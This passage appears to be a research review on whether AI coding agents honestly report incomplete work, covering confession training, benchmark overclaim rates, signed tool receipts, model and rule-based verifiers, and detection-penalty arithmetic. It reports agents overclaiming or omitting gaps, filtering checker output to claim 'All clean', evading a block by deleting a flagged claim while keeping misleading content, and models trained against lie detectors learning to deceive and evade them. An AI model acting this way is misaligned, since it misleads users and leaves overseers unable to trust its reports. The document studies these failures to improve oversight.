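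Training on the admissions alone largely failed. When the model saw the wrong answers in the examples but wasn't trained to produce them, it detected far fewer hidden objectives on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any. A likely reason is that the model was already honest about these simple mistakes. Before training, it correctly judged its answers 99% of the time. Training it only to give wrong answers cut this to 72%, which left some dishonesty for training on the admissions to correct. Similarly, a developer who wants honest scope statements should probably train on long reviews in which agents conceal gaps, rather than short ones where they already report accurately.

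Teaching a model to give wrong answers could make it less accurate in general. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. But in a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li used easier factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the model without this training on a repeat attempt, so developers could hardly release the trained model to users.

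Li and colleagues had already tried using the trained model only as an auditor, questioning it about work done by the ordinary GPT-4.1. Detection got slightly worse, recovery of details dropped by more, and the auditor was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. These results give some support to having a model report on its own work. Barak and colleagues also suspect this is better, because the model can draw on its internal activity.

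Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it had made by itself. Its error rate on the factual questions stayed at 11%, but the honesty transferred poorly. To measure this, they told each model to conceal its mistakes, then subtracted its rate of false admissions from its rate of true ones. The difference was only 5 points after training on the model's own errors, about the same as with no training, compared with 48 points after training on wrong answers the model would never have given.

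It isn't clear why. The results were similar whether the model held its mistaken beliefs weakly or strongly, which counts against the explanation that a model believes its own mistakes and so learns nothing about admitting a known falsehood. All this work used GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run per version, so it's too early to recommend a training method. The results do suggest that a model can pass an honesty test that is close to its training examples and fail when the situation changes.

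### When nobody rewards the admission

How often a model admits failure can also change by accident. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small model that could already report failures. The model's task was to combine four numbers to reach a target. Training rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether the model admitted a wrong one.

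The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solutions. Even versions that shared the first half of their training could have very different admission rates, with 11% and 88% in the most extreme case. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also varied widely. Smaller tests on some other model families didn't show such large differences, so the variation isn't inevitable. But a developer can't assume that the next model will report failures as well as the last one did.

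Rewarding admissions of failure directly can help, but only while the model still makes some. In a related coding experiment, rewarding a report did not bring it back once the model had stopped making it. Feng and colleagues therefore tried penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. With the penalty, the share of failures that the 7-billion-parameter model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it left unmentioned fell from 21% to 2%. In the smaller models, the penalty made admissions more consistent but reduced the number of problems solved.

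Two further results favour explicit forms. A polite phrase with no rule for when to use it appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the training run. When the researchers tied it to a visible marker, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end. In the arithmetic task, supplying the first few words of a failure report also made admissions more consistent, but adding a message that the answer was wrong helped no more than adding a paragraph break. A field heading might work similarly to those first few words, though an agent can fill in a field consistently without telling the truth.

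### Why OverclaimBench doesn't settle the question

The GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, despite OpenAI's earlier training on admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues give the counts for each model.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
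| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 219 | 14 | 99 | 106 |

These figures are strong evidence against assuming that OpenAI's training had fixed the agents' ordinary reports. They don't test confessions, because Smyth and colleagues graded the final reply and the saved brief and never asked for a separate account afterwards. They also don't show whether the GPT-5.6 models had any confession training. Even if the models had, a model could learn to write a misleading brief and then confess to it honestly, because the reward for a confession is designed not to affect the reward for the answer.

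Researchers could test this directly by asking for a confession after each of the 219 incomplete runs and comparing it with the transcript. The comparison would show whether the model listed "review every file" as an objective and whether it then admitted missing some. The models would have a better chance of confessing accurately than in tasks where they are confused about their own mistakes, because the files they opened are on record.

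If an agent fills in the form as part of its final reply, and training scores that reply for looking complete, the form comes under the same pressure to look complete as the rest of the report. To follow OpenAI's approach, the developer would have to request the form separately after the work is finished, reward it only for accuracy, and make sure the reviewer sees it.

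## Which entries can be checked, and by whom?

Rewarding a form for accuracy requires a way to check its entries. Software can take the counts from the transcript without asking the agent. For many other entries, the agent can point to a record that a reviewer can open. For the rest, mostly the agent's reasons and the options it never tried, the reviewer has only the agent's word.

### The 40-file run, entry by entry

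A computed field is one that software fills in from the transcript. An evidence pointer links an entry to the command, output or file version that supports it. The report on the invented run needs both, although some entries can't have either.

| Entry | Who supplies it | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 31 of 40 files; names of the other 9 | Software | Compare the requested files with the tool results |
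| 209 tests passed, 0 failed, 3 never ran | Software | Read the test program's output |
| Using one time zone for all dates broke existing tests | Agent, with a pointer to that test run | Open the output, or reapply the fix and rerun the tests |
| The third fix corrects the dates | Agent, with a pointer to the final test run | Find out whether any of the 209 tests cover dates |
| A new date library would have changed too much code | Agent alone | No record of the reason |
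| The agent considered no other options | Agent alone | No record |

Computed fields still need careful definitions. An agent can read a file with a dedicated tool or print it with a general command, so software that counts only calls to the dedicated tool will miscount the files read. Smyth and colleagues avoided this by searching the tool results for text unique to each file. The order of events matters too. If the agent edited a file after its last test run, the 209 passes apply to an earlier version of the program, and software can mark them as out of date.

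The user cares most about the fourth row, which the pointer only partly verifies. The pointer can show that 209 tests passed, but someone still has to judge whether those tests would have failed if the dates were wrong.

### Records the agent can't forge

A computed field is only as trustworthy as the record behind it, so the agent must not be able to write or edit that record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one way to do this. The model requests a tool call, and a separate program, the runtime, makes the call and stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the input and the output. The runtime signs each receipt with a key that the model cannot access. If the model reports a call that never happened, no valid receipt will match it.

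Because the runtime writes a receipt for every call, software can also list the calls a report leaves out. In the invented run, the failed tests after the first fix would have a receipt even if the agent wrote only "tests pass".

Basu also has the model label each claim by its source, such as a tool's output, an inference from that output, or an empty search result. Software applies a different check to each kind. For an inference, it checks only that the underlying facts exist, and for a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the search returned nothing. In a test on 1,800 constructed responses, the system caught 91% of the planted errors and flagged 4% of the clean responses. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, partly because the check on inferences depends on the model labelling its claims honestly.

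It also missed about one in eight wrong counts, although the receipt contained the right number. Software first has to find the number in the agent's sentence, and Basu attributes slightly weaker results in Chinese to the way the language groups large numbers. A numeric field would make the number much easier to find, and with a computed field the agent wouldn't have to supply the count at all.

A reviewer may not want to rely on the runtime either. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should write and sign the record, then submit it to a separate log. The owner could then reconstruct the agent's payments or bookings from records written by the other party to each transaction. The method helps less when an agent only edits local files, because no outside service is involved.

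### A genuine record attached to the wrong claim

A signed record can be genuine but unrelated to the entry that cites it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a valid citation or log came from a different claim, run or version of a source. Its receipts link the exact claim to the passage it cites, the steps that led to it and the version of the source, and they exposed 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. The receipts don't show whether the passage supports the claim, which the paper leaves to another check.

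*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies the same problem in computer networks. Several agents each configured part of a network, and none could see all of it. Before the system accepted the work as complete, a broker program collected a fixed list of observations from named routers. Agents could not create or alter the broker's records, and any successful configuration change made all earlier observations out of date.

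The researchers then prepared 27 dossiers of evidence that looked satisfactory but contained a record from the wrong router, a swapped record, or observations from before a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, including nine for networks that had since failed, while fixed rules about the evidence's origin and age rejected them all.

Even a genuine, current record can prove less than the agent claims. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran a program that checks code for errors, filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The filtered output showed only that the check had run, and a reader might have noticed this if the agent had shown the output next to its claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming to have finished state which version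 of the work it means, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. They haven't tested whether this would change reviewers' decisions.

### What does "tests: pass" prove?

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives an example of a program that accepts an agent's work if the output contains the text "tests: pass". The program would accept work from an agent that wrote those words without running any tests, because it checks only the report's format. Verifying the content would require running the tests or reading a record of them that the agent didn't write.

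In a second example, software treats a session as complete when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. All three conditions test whether the agent followed a procedure, and repeating the confirmation adds no evidence about the code.

Similarly, a script that rejects blank fields would accept either "212 passed" or "209 passed, 3 not run" unless it also compared the numbers with the test program's output.

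Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that extra automatic checks can make human review worse. When reviewers have more changes than they can inspect, they rely on whatever signal is easiest to read, and each additional passed check gives them less reason to open the code. The argument is based on the limits of reviewers' time, not on measurements. It is less persuasive for file counts, which people would be slow to check by hand anyway. But a form full of verified counts could plausibly make an unverified statement such as "the third fix corrects the dates" look better supported than it is.

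### Can another model check the rest?

A person or another model must check claims that need interpretation. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, using their categories of false claim to guide what it examines. They compared it with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both versions received the report and the transcript leading up to it, but not the user's later complaints.

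| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

The counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages and the total of 2,356 claims. In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when someone clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the plain request missed. FaithDetector also flagged an agent's claim that installing some packages had generated a particular file. The file had been missing before, and the installation had succeeded and normally creates the file, but nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed.

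This is far better than the judges did in Advani's study, although the tasks differ. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. The comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from the categories, because the two versions differed in other ways.

FaithDetector examines only the claims a report makes, so it may have nothing to flag if the report never mentions the nine unopened files. If the format requires a count, FaithDetector has a claim to check.

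Zhang and colleagues had a much worse result with model verifiers. They took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, with one defect per version:

- an outdated snapshot
- output credited to a command that wasn't on the agreed list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

All 24 altered dossiers were well formed and passed the system's existing rules. Two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all of them. Both made the same decisions each time the researchers repeated the test, so their consistency was not evidence of accuracy. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound dossiers. The comparison favoured this checker because the researchers had written its rules for the same four kinds of defect they planted, and it could have missed a fifth kind.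 Still, if a designer can describe a defect exactly, a rule is the safer way to catch it.

Models do better with a narrower question. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAURON, in which one model searches the transcript and the final state of the files, then proposes claims with the location of the evidence for each. Software compares exact values. A separate model judges anything that needs interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the system can't retrieve the cited source, it rejects the claim.

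On 637 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a planted fault, SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other judges that received the full transcript caught 74% and 84% of the faults, with false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean runs. Many faults can't be caught without the transcript, but a model that has it can still miss them.

Sanayei and colleagues also found that accuracy was almost the same when a model, rather than software, compared exact values. This seems to conflict with the network study. The results probably differ because SAURON's checker compares one claim with one passage, while the network verifiers had to find an unspecified problem in a whole dossier. The studies also used different models, and SAURON's best results came from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

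### Rejecting claims that nobody can check

A stricter option is to reject any claim about the status of the work unless someone has defined a check for it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) included such a rule in a simulation with invented patients. Six agents wrote entries for medical records, stating, for example, whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding. Eleven rules checked each entry before it went into the record, and in one version of the simulation a language model also reviewed what the rules had let through.

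| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | No blocks |
| With the 11 rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| With the rules and a model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

The improvement from the rules alone was small enough to be chance, but the improvement from both together was not. The rule against status claims without a defined check caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks, mostly by rejecting statements that a task was complete. These blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed correctly, because agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. But in a hospital, each block might take up somebody's time.

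A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block. Some agents got past the block by deleting the rejected status claim and resubmitting the misleading content without it. A rule that rejects unsupported claims can therefore turn an overclaim into an omission, unless the form also requires an entry in the claim's field.

The study also shows that an evidence pointer can be accurate when the statement it supports is wrong. In many cases the researchers had planted a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter with the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Agents wrote 268 seriously wrong statements in these cases, and 156 of them cited the misleading document. A reviewer who followed one of those pointers would have found a source that matched the agent's statement. Only a comparison with the department's own report would have exposed the error. Eminovic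 and colleagues tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, and it did no better.

### When the tool leaves something out first

An agent can also leave out a fact because its tools never supplied it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 found 4,772 matches, but the tool returned only the first 20, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported "Searched the FULL text" after examining at most the first million characters.

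A computed field would not have helped with the first search. The runtime would have recorded 20 results, signed the receipt and put a wrong total in the report. Basu acknowledges that a receipt stays valid when the tool's own data is wrong.

Jeffries changed only the text around the search results. Three models then answered a question using each version, and two model graders checked the answers for claims that the evidence didn't support.

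| What the original text left out | Overclaims with the original text | Overclaims with the repaired text |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on how much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

The repaired text also contained some instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, so disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. The figures also come from a stress test, in which Jeffries chose failures already known from this system and the agents couldn't run a second search. Labels hardly helped with identifiers. Agents kept presenting a document's number as the number of a scanned page, and he recommends that software enforce the distinction.

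Model verifiers depended just as much on the tool's wording. For the first three kinds of failure, they accepted a fixed set of false answers in all 90 verdicts when shown the original text, and rejected them in all 90 when shown the repaired text. In a further test, on false answers written by agents, Jeffries varied both the facts and the question.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted with the tool's output only | Accepted when told the missing facts |
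|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier that only checks whether the transcript supports an entry will therefore approve an error that the transcript contains. If the agent in the invented run had looked for relevant files with a search that stopped at 31 results and printed "Found 31 files", it could have honestly reported 31 of 31. Software would have to take the total from the user's request or the folder itself, not from the search, to reveal the other nine.

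### When does a false entry stop paying?

Checking can also discourage false entries, if getting caught costs enough. Let *g* be what an agent gains from an undetected false entry compared with a true one, *p* the chance of detection, and *L* what it loses if caught compared with getting away with it. A false entry stops paying when

*p* × *L* > *g*.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) assigns 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. An undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth, but detection lowers its score by 3, so lying scores worse than the truth on average once the chance of detection exceeds one third.

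Real checkers also flag some true entries. If they do so at a rate *f*, with the same loss, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *L* > *g*. The table applies this condition to several kinds of checking and assumes for simplicity that the error rates stay fixed.

| Type of check | False entries caught | True entries flagged | Loss needed to deter a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
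| Error-free software compares every file count with the transcript | 100% | 0% | More than the gain |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 1.2 times the gain |
| Plain request to the same model | 59.7% | 4.2% | 1.8 times the gain |
| Error-free human audit of one report in 20 | 5% | 0% | 20 times the gain |
| No record to check against | 0% | 0% | No loss is enough |

A made-up reason for dropping an alternative belongs in the last row. An unmentioned gap would also belong there if the checker examined only the report's claims, but it belongs in the top row if the format requires a file count.

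### What is a penalty to a model?

During training, a penalty is a lower reward, which makes the model less likely to produce similar output later. After release, rejecting a report doesn't normally change the model, so the next run is just as likely to contain a false entry. Rejection can still protect the user from a false entry in the current report, and may get the agent to open the missing files. It reduces false entries in future runs only if the developer uses rejected reports in later training.

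Training also undermines the assumption that the chance of detection stays fixed. A checker may catch 87% of false entries on average but almost none of a particular kind. If the model produces entries of that kind during training, it earns the full reward for them, so training makes them more common. The same could happen with the judge that scores OpenAI's confessions.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with small Llama models and a lie detector that read the original model's internal activity. In some versions, the trained model deceived users in more than 85% of its responses and evaded the detector. It became honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when training penalized it heavily enough for departing from its original behaviour. A training method that used fixed examples instead of the model's own attempts kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because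 the model had fewer chances to learn which lies the detector missed. All the lies directly contradicted information the model had been given, so the experiment provides little evidence about omissions.

Weak checkers cause similar problems outside lie detection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained with a weak and a strong verifier, each scoring answers against a list of criteria. At first, about 39% of the weak verifier's new credits were wrong, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. According to stronger judges, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked partway through training, while the other model kept improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses mathematically how the average reward can rise while correct answers become rarer. In a simple setting, using audits to correct the reward reduced the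 problem.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports on the same work, so that agents are not rewarded for simply writing less. One report overstates the work, one is accurate and one hedges too much. All three should get the same task score, but the accurate one should get the best reporting score. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program but had left one unfinished. An accurate report would still claim the six finished updates and flag the seventh as unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but hide real progress. Yang and colleagues have not yet trained a model this way.

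An agent can't lie in a field that software fills in, but it can change how it works to improve the number recorded there. For example, if training rewarded a high count of opened files under OverclaimBench's one-line rule, the agent could learn to run a text search across all 40 files instead of reading them.
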